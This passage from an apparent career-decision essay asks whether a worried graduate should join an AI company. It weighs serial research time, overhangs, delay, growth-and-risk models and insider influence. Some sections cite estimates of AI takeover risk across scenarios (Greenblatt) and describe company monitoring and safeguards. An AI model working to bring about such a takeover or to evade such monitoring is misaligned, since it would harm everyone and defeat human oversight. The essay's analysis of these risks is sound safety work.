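Soares took the argument further in *A note about differential technological development*. He imagined that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Large teams can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year chunks. The other 100 consist of four strands that take 25 years each, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, work that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel research, because the 25-year strands can't be finished in the 24 years left. Soares was criticising researchers who say their work is good overall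 because it advances alignment more than capabilities. He thought many of them were advancing parallel research but reducing the time left for serial research, which was the bottleneck.

He thought that observing how current systems behave is mostly parallel work, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial. A reader objected that his examples came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering speeds up far more with more resources, as it does in wartime. Another replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. A third doubted that anyone needs a complete theory. If progress is slow enough, and developers can align today's systems well enough for those systems to help align the next ones, safety methods might stay ahead of capabilities.

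This last possibility matters more now that AI agents do part of the research. A company can run many copies of an agent, but Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why copies don't remove the serial steps. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test an improvement, probably several times. Many AI experiments also consist of computations that must wait for earlier ones. Trammell writes about technological progress in general, but safety researchers run the same kinds of experiment.

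AI can still shorten each step, so a strand that takes people 25 years might take AI far less. Law benefits less. An agent can draft a bill in minutes, but legislators still have to debate it, and a new regulator needs time to find out which of its rules work.

### From a lost day to added risk

Suppose researchers must finish a certain body of work before dangerous AI arrives, and partial progress is useless. A lost day then changes the outcome only if they would have finished on that day. If every date in the next 30 years is equally likely to be the finishing date, and AI arrives within that period, the chance of this is about 91 in a million. If unfinished work leads to catastrophe half the time, the lost day adds about 46 in a million to the risk of catastrophe.

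Lost preparation time does the most harm when success is in doubt. If AGI is three years away and the essential work takes 25 years, losing a week makes no difference, because researchers would have failed anyway. The most pessimistic defenders of the acceleration objection therefore have less reason to worry about lost time.

A pessimist can reasonably answer that partial progress may lower the risk after all, and that governments may agree on a long delay. In AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If a similar agreement is possible, the days before it are valuable because governments need them to negotiate.

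If partial progress does help, the harm of a lost day depends on how fast the risk falls as people get more time. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five scenarios that differ in political will and in time for safety work. Charbel Raphael's forum page lists the risk of AI takeover in each: 7% with ten years for safety work, 13% with one to three years, 20% with several months, and 45% and 75% in the two scenarios with the least political will.

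We can turn these figures into a risk per day by taking two years and half a year as the middle of the shorter ranges. Carlsmith gives another estimate in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He thinks a year's delay could quite easily reduce the risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, at least for the first few years. He works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity.

| Estimate | Fall in risk per extra year | Risk added by a lost day |
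|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's illustration from 2015 | 0.125 points | 3.4 in a million |
| Carlsmith | 0.1 to 1 point | 3 to 27 in a million |
| Greenblatt, between two and ten years | 0.75 points | 21 in a million |
| Greenblatt, between six months and two years | 4.7 points | 128 in a million |

Greenblatt's figures probably overstate the effect of time alone, because a world with enough political will to spend ten years on safety would also have more safety funding and more cooperation between countries.

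On this range, an average researcher, who might speed up the field by 16 minutes, would add between 0.03 and 1.4 in a million to the risk. The unusually influential researcher, who might speed it up by 13 hours, would add about 1.5 to 70 in a million.

### Are later days worth more?

Many people think a month of preparation is much more valuable when systems are nearly dangerous than it is years earlier, because researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones and governments are more likely to pay attention. Another of the 80,000 Hours experts said that shortening timelines today does little harm to safety compared with the benefit of being in a better position near the critical period.

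Christiano argued in 2023 that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe. He thought the world would probably have been better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010. The field might then have reached its 2023 level by about 2018, with the easy improvements already used up and more time to respond to the danger. In his view, faster progress went from good to bad around the time of GPT-3. The Conjecture researchers, who opposed him on much else, put the change at about GPT-2.

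Bostrom used a similar idea in a 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence. In his model, safety research makes moderate progress before AGI exists. Progress is then very fast for some weeks or months, because researchers can examine the actual system and use its abilities, and stays fairly fast for about another year, until the easy problems run out. In the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Bostrom assumed the rates of progress in his model rather than measuring them, and part of his case for speed rests on benefits of AI unrelated to preparation.

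A reader of Soares's post tried to estimate the value of late time by considering the period between people understanding roughly how AGI will work and the arrival of strong superintelligence. The reader guessed that each doubling of this period was worth 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future. If the period is two years, doubling it adds two years, so each added day is worth about 7 to 14 millionths of the future's value. If it is three months, each added day is worth about 55 to 110 millionths. Another reader expected people to build superintelligence before they understood what it consisted of, which would leave no such period. A third asked why capabilities work by concerned people should lengthen the period, when it might bring its start and end forward equally.

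Soares himself doubted that there would be much time at the end. He expected several teams to make the crucial discoveries around the same time, secrets to leak, and excited people to persuade themselves that it was fine to go ahead. If he is right, most of the useful time comes before the dangerous systems exist, even if each early day is less productive than a later one.

Some worry instead that early work is wasted. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that past attempts to solve alignment mainly through theory achieved little and spread misleading ideas, and that research would stall again during a pause. But an 80,000 Hours expert who was sympathetic to the case for late time pointed out that much alignment research, including theory and interpretability (the study of how models work internally), doesn't need the most capable systems.

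The early days in Christiano's comparison may also be over. He made it in 2023, and he now sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If he is right, preparation time lost today already comes from the later, more valuable period.

### The overhang argument

Holding back now can also shorten the late period, because better chips, unspent money and untried methods build up into an overhang that developers can use all at once when the restraint ends.

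Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If developers stopped large training runs for two years but kept improving their algorithms at that rate, they would then need only an eighth as much computing power to reach the same performance.

One reason Shah gave for being sceptical of slowing AI down is that larger overhangs make it easier for a future misaligned AI to take over. Christiano applied the overhang argument to RLHF. Without RLHF, he argued, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. An 80,000 Hours expert argued that if companies spend more on training now, they will have less room to raise their spending suddenly around the time of AGI.

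In a simple example of how restraint could backfire, today's AI is at level 4, nearly dangerous AI is at level 8, dangerous AI is at level 10, and the field gains one level a year. Dangerous AI arrives in six years, and people have two years with nearly dangerous systems. If developers stop for two years at level 7, then gain three levels a year until they are back on the old trend, dangerous AI still arrives in six years. But they go from level 8 to level 10 in eight months, so the pause shortens the valuable period with nearly dangerous systems without delaying dangerous AI. If they paused at level 4 instead, they would catch up by level 7, and people would still have two years with nearly dangerous systems.

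Developers might not catch up completely. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* thought progress might return only partway to its old trend, so powerful AI would still arrive later.

Christiano's guess that the field would later lose half of an early gain also falls in between. If he is right, an extra year of progress now means the world loses a year with weaker systems and later gains half a year with stronger ones. The two effects cancel out if a year with stronger systems is worth twice as much as a year with weaker ones.

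His reasoning can be made general. Let *c* be the fraction of the lost time that slower progress gives back, and *r* the value of a late day divided by that of an early day. Each early day lost then costs 1 − *cr*, and brings the end 1 − *c* days closer. Measured in early days, the harm per day of earlier arrival is

**(1 − *cr*) / (1 − *c*)**

| Value of a late day, in early days | Harm if nothing comes back | Harm if a quarter comes back | Harm if half comes back |
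|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | −1 |

A negative number means the acceleration makes the world safer. The overhang argument therefore works only if late time is worth more than early time and slower progress later restores a good part of the lost time. The preliminary AI Impacts data suggested that big advances don't slow later progress at all. If so, the first column applies and the argument fails.

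The fraction also depends on the kind of work. Christiano thought that failing to think of RLHF or chain-of-thought prompting was a particularly bad reason for progress to be slow, since people would soon think of them. Keeping an easy trick secret gains little time overall and may shorten the final period before dangerous AI arrives. Chip factories take years to build whenever construction starts, so delaying one is more likely to delay dangerous AI too.

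### Is closing an overhang just faster progress?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that closing an overhang requires discovering capabilities sooner, which uses up preparation time. It adds that a technique that is safe with one model may be dangerous with the next, and that no theory can yet predict where the limit is. Shah answered that Christiano had already acknowledged this harm and was arguing that discovering capabilities also has a benefit, which people should count.

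Shah is right that the reply doesn't refute the argument. But it does rule out a lazy version, in which someone calls their work "closing an overhang" and treats the acceleration as free. A commenter on the essay set out when closing an overhang would be obviously good:

- Somebody is almost certain to close it sooner or later.
- Closing it early doesn't speed up anything that comes afterwards. Impressive demonstrations don't attract money sooner, and people don't gain new insights from having longer to use the system.
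- The overhang isn't the only thing standing between the world and AGI.

The commenter imagined a button that instantly completes five years of capabilities research, then stops all such research for five years before it resumes exactly as before. If AGI were certain to arrive in ten years, pressing the button wouldn't change that date, but it would give people five extra years with more advanced systems. Real projects differ from the button because none guarantees that research will stop for five years afterward.

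Closing an overhang can do more good than harm even if these conditions are not fully met. In the table above, it can do so despite some acceleration, provided that it restores enough valuable late time. The commenter still thought the benefit was usually much smaller than the harm. Shah wanted an argument for that, and neither offered numbers.

Most of this doesn't apply to the graduate. If they turn the job down, the company still uses its chips and its investors still spend their money. One person's refusal can hold back only the methods that person would have found, and others may soon find those. Large stores of unused hardware and money come from pauses that bind whole companies.

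### Does extra time go to safety?

Every estimate so far assumes that people would use the extra time to prepare. In early 2023 Christiano predicted that alignment would receive 5 to 50% of total investment in AI, depending on how severe the risk looked. If the danger was significant but subtle, he expected concern about it to delay development by three to six months. A researcher at Conjecture expected alignment to receive 1 to 5%, and doubted that more money and time would easily turn into useful research. The Conjecture team also warned that people who learn about the danger of AI sometimes respond by building it faster.

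OpenAI's experience with the restrictions on its Astra model is mildly discouraging, because researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models. Some of that work may have been safety research, but delaying one model doesn't automatically lead to preparation. A better test would be how much staff and computing power a company moves to safety while it holds back a release.

Forethought expects that if companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, people concerned about safety won't be able to spend most of their resources effectively, because it takes time to start projects and train researchers. In that case, an extra year would help even without new funding.

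A long time to prepare seems unlikely in Greenblatt's scenarios. Charbel Raphael's page lists a 15% chance for the two scenarios with a year or more for safety work, and a 60% chance for the two with the least political will. Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly try to improve the middle scenarios, where much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

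## Checking whether an earlier arrival could be better

The estimates of the harm from losing a day of preparation leave out what people might gain from having advanced AI a day sooner. It could cure diseases or protect the world from other dangers. If those gains outweigh the harm from having less time to prepare, speeding up the field makes the world safer or better, and the acceleration objection fails whatever else the job achieves.

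### If everything happened sooner

In 2014 Christiano argued against the common view that progress in technology and wealth is so valuable that speeding it up must do great good. He accepted this view for the next hundred years, and perhaps the next five hundred, but argued that progress must eventually slow almost to nothing. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that if growth continued at 1% of its current rate for 1% of the Sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy would have to be about 10^140 times as valuable as all of modern society. People born after progress slows will live about equally well whether their ancestors reached that point early or late.

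Christiano imagined replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. Life between 1800 and 1900 would be much better, but afterwards the same things would happen a hundred years sooner, including the disasters. Almost every threat that could permanently damage humanity's prospects comes from human activity, so faster progress brings forward problems at almost the same rate as the means of solving them. It matters far more whether people learn to solve problems faster than they create them. He thought changes in this relative speed were about ten times as important as changes in overall speed.

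This undermines both the usual case for acceleration and the simplest case against it. If the graduate could bring *everything* forward by a day, including safety research and legislation, the world would be just as well prepared when dangerous AI arrived. On Christiano's argument, a job at an AI company does lasting harm only if it advances AI more than protections against it.

The main objection is that some dangers arrive at a time that doesn't depend on technology. An asteroid would, and hostile aliens might, so faster progress would leave humanity better equipped to meet them. Christiano put the risk from all natural and alien threats together at less than 0.01% a year. A commenter replied that this was a lot, since it comes to about 10% over a thousand years. Christiano answered that the length of the period makes no difference, because moving progress forward by a year spares humanity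 only one year of this risk. Anyone worried about asteroids could do more good by preparing for them than by speeding up progress in general.

He seems right about that. A risk of 0.01% a year is about 0.27 in a million per day, a tenth of the lowest estimate of the risk added by losing a day of preparation.

Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could strike while the world waits for AI. Speeding up only AI doesn't bring those dangers forward, so it shortens the time the world is exposed to them before AI arrives. GiveWell estimates this benefit at about 4.5 in a million per day. The estimate leaves out the possibility that AI may worsen some of these dangers as it develops, for instance by helping people design pathogens.

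In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord showed that the value of speeding up progress depends heavily on what finally ends humanity. If the end comes on a fixed date, such as when the Sun burns out, then advancing all progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final, probably much higher, quality. If people end their own history by inventing something fatal, the invention also comes a year sooner, and humanity loses a year. Ord compared this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. He didn't try to settle which ending is more likely. For someone who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everyone, the second case applies, and by Ord's reasoning advancing all progress would lose a year.

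### Do richer societies make themselves safer?

Christiano treated speed as roughly neutral in the long run, but the economist Philip Trammell and his co-author Leopold Aschenbrenner think it often reduces risk. They start by arguing that a world that stayed forever at today's level of technology would risk a nuclear catastrophe every year, and eventually one would happen.

Suppose the yearly danger δ depends only on the level of technology *A*. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write the total risk as

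**X = ∫ δ(*A*) / (d*A*/d*t*) d*A***

and the chance that civilisation survives as e^(−X). Each level of technology contributes its yearly danger multiplied by the time the world spends there. If progress doubles in speed, the world spends half as long at each level and runs half the risk. People living through a surge may find it reckless, because they reach more dangerous technology sooner, but they also get past it sooner. This helps only if the danger eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise a catastrophe is certain at any speed.

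Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to fall because safety is a luxury. In their model a planner decides what share *x* of possible consumption to allow, and gives up the rest for safety:

**δ = δ̄ × *A*^α × *x*^β, with β > α > 0**

New technology raises the danger, and giving up consumption lowers it. Because β is larger than α, a society that put all its new wealth into safety would become steadily safer. A poor society needs the consumption too badly to do this. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up more of it for safety. The yearly danger therefore rises, peaks and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. For the danger to fall fast enough, the value of extra consumption must shrink quickly as people get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the economic evidence supports this condition.

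In the main example, technology grows by 2% a year, the danger today is 0.1% a year and peaks in about 25 years, and civilisation has a 65% chance of survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 2 in a million for each day gained. This benefit is slightly smaller than the lowest estimate of the harm from losing a day of preparation for AI.

The result holds for a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the danger speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it fails because only technology speeds up. Suppose the yearly danger is *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology, which raises the danger, and the denominator represents laws and institutions that reduce it at a fixed pace. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the total risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows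 as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. This closely resembles the situation that worries defenders of the acceleration objection, in which AI development speeds up but lawmaking doesn't.

The basic model also assumes that the danger comes from *having* a technology. With AI, much of the danger may come from *developing* the next one, because nobody knows what a more capable system will do until someone builds it. Hurrying doesn't remove any of these development steps. To allow for this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly danger depend on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If policy stays the same, faster progress lowers the total risk when ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged when ζ is 1, and raises it when ζ is above 1. If researchers who hurry learn less between steps, as the acceleration objection claims, each step becomes more dangerous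 and ζ is above 1.

A good policy response makes faster development safe in more cases, because one precaution can cover several risky experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases guards against accidents at every laboratory nearby, though each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula exaggerates this advantage.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies the distinction to AI. Slowing down adds months in which existing models can do harm, and it doesn't by itself make each advance less dangerous, so a delay helps only if people use it for productive safety research. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. In his model, a developer spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original path a year late while still using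 its spare computing power for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only about 70% as productive as the project's judgements imply. Nobody has measured that productivity, so the 8% is only an illustration, but it shows that a delay can greatly reduce the risk even in a model that includes the dangers of waiting.

Critics have also questioned whether wealth would bring safety. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that in an early version of the growth model the danger came from consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. In the 2024 version technology raises the danger directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers him. They still assume that the planner responds optimally to danger, and accept that a severe and lasting failure of policy could make slower progress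 safer. Many people who fear AI think governments are failing in this way.

A participant in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that the argument fails if the peak in risk is very high, as it might be with AGI. In the model, however, a high peak is a reason to get past it quickly. The objection is stronger if people can lower the peak before they reach it. The same participant pointed out that society could spend a larger share of its resources on safety without slowing growth.

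The newsletter article *AI acceleration* nevertheless presents the model as support for speeding up AI in particular. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't support that conclusion. They write that promoting vaccines and discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more for safety than changing the speed of all research. In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. Above that rate, faster growth adds to the risk, and the graduate can't use a general model of growth to determine whether AI is above or below it.

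### The deaths that delay allows

According to *AI acceleration*, the economist Chad Jones found that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction, but he made an exception for AI that helps people live longer. Longer life is the main benefit in Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and asks which launch date is best for people already alive.

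In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence is launched and they survive, medicine keeps their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they can expect about 1,400 more years. If the launch kills everybody with probability *p*, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *p* below 97%.

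That model offers only two choices, now or never. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at *p₀* and falls at rate *r*, and the yearly death rate is *m₀* = 1/40 before superintelligence and *m₁* = 1/1,400 afterwards, the best time to wait is

**t\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)]**

or no time at all if this is negative. People should keep waiting for as long as another year of research saves more lives than another year of disease and ageing takes. The formula gives these waiting times:

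| Risk if launched now | Risk falls by 1% of its level a year | Falls by 10% a year | Falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits come when research moves at a moderate pace. When research is very slow, waiting is pointless unless the risk is extreme, and when it is very fast, waiting soon becomes unnecessary.

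Bostrom adds that people should usually wait longer if they care less about the distant future, since centuries of extra life are then worth less to them. They should also wait longer if they dislike gambling with the years they have, but launch sooner if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. A medical breakthrough could change the answer more than any of these. If people became confident that ordinary medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most of them would still be alive. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

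His table of waiting times probably overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people are young enough to wait a decade with little risk of dying. If the danger starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the real death rate would justify waiting several years rather than eight months.

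The best launch date also differs from person to person. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time left, but they may not agree. Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old mathematician, writes in *full speed ahead* that the case for accelerating AI is abhorrent under present circumstances, and he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

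Bostrom's advice to move quickly to AGI and then pause depends partly on the fast safety research he expects during the pause. If competition leaves no time for that research, this reason for moving quickly no longer applies. He also thinks small changes to the length of the pause probably matter more than small changes to the date of AGI, and the graduate's job would mostly affect the date.

### Can anyone predict more than the near future?

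Bostrom sets future generations aside to keep his analysis manageable. Matthew Barnett, who favours accelerating AI, thinks they should carry little weight in the decision anyway. Experts can't agree on what a housing law will do over the next thirty years, so he sees no credible way to predict what a delay to AI would do over billions of years. He would judge AI by its foreseeable effects, as people judge other policies, and he expects those effects to be faster medical progress and much greater prosperity.

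Barnett also rejects the usual reason for treating extinction by AI as a special case, which is that all future life would be lost. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no intelligent life on Earth, but he thinks an AI that did so would probably build a civilisation of its own, so he would count only the eight billion deaths. Many people would object that such a civilisation might feel nothing, or might care about nothing that humans value. Barnett thinks the first worry rests on a confusion about consciousness. Even if it were right, he says, its defenders would have to show that a delay changes the distant future permanently rather than postponing the same outcome.

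Barnett would accept a year's delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that lowered it by one. Those delays would reduce the risk by about 274 and 2.7 in a million per day, and nearly all the estimates of the harm of a lost day fall between these two figures. So by his own standard, whether to delay depends on how much safer it would make the world.

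He thinks the answer is hardly at all. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and he believes AI is following the same pattern. This history is good evidence about failures that people survive and notice, but much weaker evidence about the AI takeover that worries a concerned person, because nobody could correct the next version afterwards. If AI killed everyone, the people whom faster medicine was meant to save would die too, so catastrophe remains a near-term effect even when the calculation is limited to people alive today.

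Another reply is that people could get the medical benefits without the danger by speeding up specialised systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and slowing down general-purpose ones. Barnett doubts this would work. More spending on medical research in 1925 wouldn't have given hospitals MRI scanners, because these also needed an industry that could produce liquid helium on a large scale. He expects cures for ageing or cancer to need similarly broad progress across the economy, and thinks only general AI agents could supply it quickly. If he is right, slowing general AI would also delay most of the medical benefits.

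### What people use instead

Stopping a technology can also do harm if people turn to something worse. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* takes an example from the writer Lewis Anslow. Opponents of nuclear power weren't campaigning for coal, but demand for electricity kept growing, so where they delayed nuclear plants, power companies burned more coal and the environment suffered. The post gives no figures for the extra coal, but the reasoning is sound, because nuclear power should be compared with what people would use instead, not with no power at all.

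The lesson applies to AI only if there is something worse for people to turn to. The post's examples are that existing models would keep spreading disinformation and replacing workers if progress stopped today. But stopping wouldn't increase those harms the way blocking nuclear plants increased the use of coal. A closer parallel would be a careful developer that slows down and loses its customers to a careless rival. The post concludes that both progress and stasis carry risks, and leaves open which is safer in a given case.

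### Existing people and future people

People who agree about all the facts can still disagree about speed, because they differ over whose interests count. Bostrom's paper takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An *impersonal* view also counts the lives of future people. In the paper's opening note, Bostrom says he had also planned to work out which timing would best reduce existential risk, but left that for later. In 2003 he argued that on the impersonal view even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity's survival more likely. If civilisation could last another million years, a year's delay loses a millionth of its future, while a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction loses, on average, a hundredth.

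On the impersonal view, the main drawback of waiting is that some other catastrophe may happen first. Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* weighs this risk against the risk from AI. In effect, people should wait as long as another year lowers the risk from AI by more than the other dangers add. Binder was surprised to find that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

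The gains from an earlier arrival can be put in the same units as the harm of lost preparation:

| What a day's earlier arrival gains | Size |
|---|---|
| Less exposure to natural and alien threats (Christiano) | Under 0.27 in a million |
| A faster passage through dangerous technology (Trammell and Aschenbrenner) | 2 in a million |
| Less exposure to other extinction risks (GiveWell) | 4.5 in a million |
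| Lives saved, as a share of everyone alive | 21 in a million |

The last row is 170,000 deaths divided by about eight billion people. It assumes that safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, so a cautious reader would reduce it. Someone who counts only existing people can compare it directly with the risk of extinction, because either way those people lose the same long lives. If future generations count equally, the 170,000 deaths still matter, but extinction would mean the loss of so many more lives that the row hardly affects the comparison.

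The graduate should therefore subtract these gains from the harm of a lost day. At Carlsmith's lower estimate of 3 in a million, the GiveWell figure alone makes an earlier arrival slightly good. At the 21 in a million implied by Greenblatt's longer scenarios, speed is about neutral if only people alive today count, and clearly harmful if future generations count too. At his 128 in a million, for a world with six months to two years to prepare, a lost day does far more harm than good on either view.

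## Weighing what concerned people achieve inside the field

Even if speeding up AI is harmful, the graduate may do more good than harm by taking the job. The main argument is that if everyone who fears advanced AI left the field, it would lose a little of its labour but most of its concern about catastrophe.

Suppose, for illustration, that concerned people make up 1% of a field that is five years from dangerous AI, and that cutting the field's effort by 1% slows progress by 0.4%. If they all leave and nobody replaces them, dangerous AI arrives about a week later. In return for that week, companies do five years of increasingly dangerous work with almost nobody on staff who worries about where it leads.

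The estimates based on Greenblatt's scenarios imply that each lost day raises the risk of catastrophe by 21 to 128 in a million, so a week's delay would lower it by 0.015 to 0.09 percentage points. The concerned people should stay if together they can lower the risk by more than that, beyond what they would achieve elsewhere. The table repeats the calculation for larger groups, assuming progress is proportional to effort^0.4.

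| Concerned share of the field | Delay if they all leave | Reduction in risk that would justify staying |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 week | 0.015 to 0.09 points |
| 5% | 5 weeks | 0.08 to 0.5 points |
| 20% | 5.6 months | 0.4 to 2.2 points |

One per cent is probably too low for the leading companies, given that more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. If a fifth of the field left, the delay would no longer be trivial, so the group would have to achieve a great deal by staying to outweigh it. But a fifth of the staff can also put far more pressure on managers than one per cent can. These delays are upper limits, because companies would hire replacements. If the replacements did 80% of the lost work, the week's delay would shrink to about a day and a half.

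The graduate is deciding only for one person. In a field of 3,000 with 30 concerned people, the graduate accounts for about a thirtieth of the week by which the group speeds up the field, and perhaps a thirtieth of the good the group does, so the comparison gives the same result for one person as for the group. It would not if influence depended on numbers. Managers may ignore one objector and listen to twenty, in which case the first few people to join achieve little.

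### What the work could achieve

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* makes the case against withdrawal mostly by listing what the world would lose, such as safety research. Companies that worry about AI hire alignment researchers, and in 2023 there were more qualified people than jobs, so fewer such companies would mean fewer researchers. Those who remained would have less access to computing power, know-how and the newest systems. The engineers building those systems would also be less interested in reading their work.

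How much access matters depends on the research. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who replied to the essay, was sceptical that alignment research in general needs cutting-edge models. But some work can hardly be done outside an AI company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes its safeguards at each stage: isolated environments for models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model internally, and protection against misuse after release. Outsiders can help build these safeguards and find their flaws only if the company gives them access.

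Working in the field also lets people influence release decisions. A tester can produce evidence that a model is unsafe, and an engineer can object before managers commit to a date. Suppose a bad decision would add one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, and the graduate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing it. That lowers the expected risk by 1 in a million, which is about the upper estimate of the harm an average researcher does by speeding up the field. The unusually influential researcher would need a chance between 1 in 7,000 and 1 in 140 to offset the harm they do. These required chances are small, but the graduate must also subtract any influence they would have had in another job, such as one with a regulator.

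The essay's third argument is that governments are more likely to restrict AI if leading AI researchers tell them it is dangerous. The Center for AI Safety listed famous AI researchers first among the signatories of its statement on extinction risk, ahead of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about the danger for much longer. According to the essay, if worried people avoid the field, the next government to consider a pause will hear from a united profession that no pause is necessary.

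This is a good argument for having *some* eminent researchers who worry, but a weaker one for a new graduate to join. Bengio earned his reputation over decades and has kept it while urging people to leave. If Christiano is right to fear an AI takeover within three years, someone who starts today will not become an authority in time.

The same deadline reduces the value of skills. One expert consulted by 80,000 Hours thought that the good done by what a junior employee learns at a leading company probably outweighs the harm from their contribution to capabilities, even on fairly pessimistic views about capabilities work. That depends on the employee later using the skills for safety. They need enough time to do so, and they must still want to, which is uncertain because people's views can drift towards those of their colleagues.

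Insiders also learn things that the public and governments do not know. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter saying that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Former OpenAI employees later joined outside experts in urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's conversion to a for-profit business (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #53*). Only people who have worked at these companies can give this kind of warning, but employees who have to ask for protection first can't count on being free to speak.

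If someone else would fill the job anyway, taking it adds less of these benefits as well as less harm. If the graduate turns down a place on a safety team, the next candidate probably worries about AI too, and would do similar research and raise similar objections. But if the graduate turns down a capabilities job, the company loses a concerned employee, because the next candidate probably does not worry about AI. A commenter on a post about working at AI companies concluded that even capabilities jobs at major companies were probably good on balance. They added that capabilities staff may see developments that the company keeps from its safety team, and that colleagues find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than someone whose job is safety.

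That is a real advantage, but it comes with the jobs that speed up the field most. It also depends on the engineer speaking up and someone with authority listening.

### A general answer or a case-by-case one

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that nearly all individual withdrawal does more harm than good, and suggests why cautious people get this wrong. They fear making things worse more than they hope to make things better. They feel responsible for harm they cause by acting, but not for harm they allow by staying away. They also doubt that a worried researcher lends credibility to the cause, but readily believe that one capabilities paper brings disaster closer, although the second effect is just as speculative.

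The author advised most people to stop worrying about acceleration and ask only how they can reduce the risk from AI. Byrnes agreed that the losses on the essay's list were real, but thought this advice was confused. Having less time for safety research is one way risk increases, so anyone trying to reduce risk has to count it. A person who ignores time can't distinguish a decision that loses almost no time and brings a large benefit from one that loses a lot of time for almost nothing.

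Byrnes wanted people to keep reassessing their involvement. Someone who joins OpenAI to promote safety should ask after a while what they are working on, whether they have promoted any of the things they meant to, what their prospects are, and whether colleagues are pressing them into views they would once have rejected. An investor in AI companies should ask what would happen without their money and whether they influence how the companies behave.

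He also mentioned a drawback that the essay leaves out. A person who builds AGI at work and campaigns against it in their free time can look like a hypocrite, which would reduce the credibility that was supposed to be one of the benefits of working in the field.

The author replied that the losses from withdrawal were so large that people could ignore their disagreements about the value of slowing down, but the table above suggests that those disagreements matter. When concerned people are few and a day of delay is worth little, they need to achieve very little to justify staying. When they make up a fifth of the field and a day of delay is worth 128 in a million, they must lower the risk by more than two percentage points. Byrnes's approach takes more effort, but it is the only one that works across that range.

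### What the 80,000 Hours experts advised

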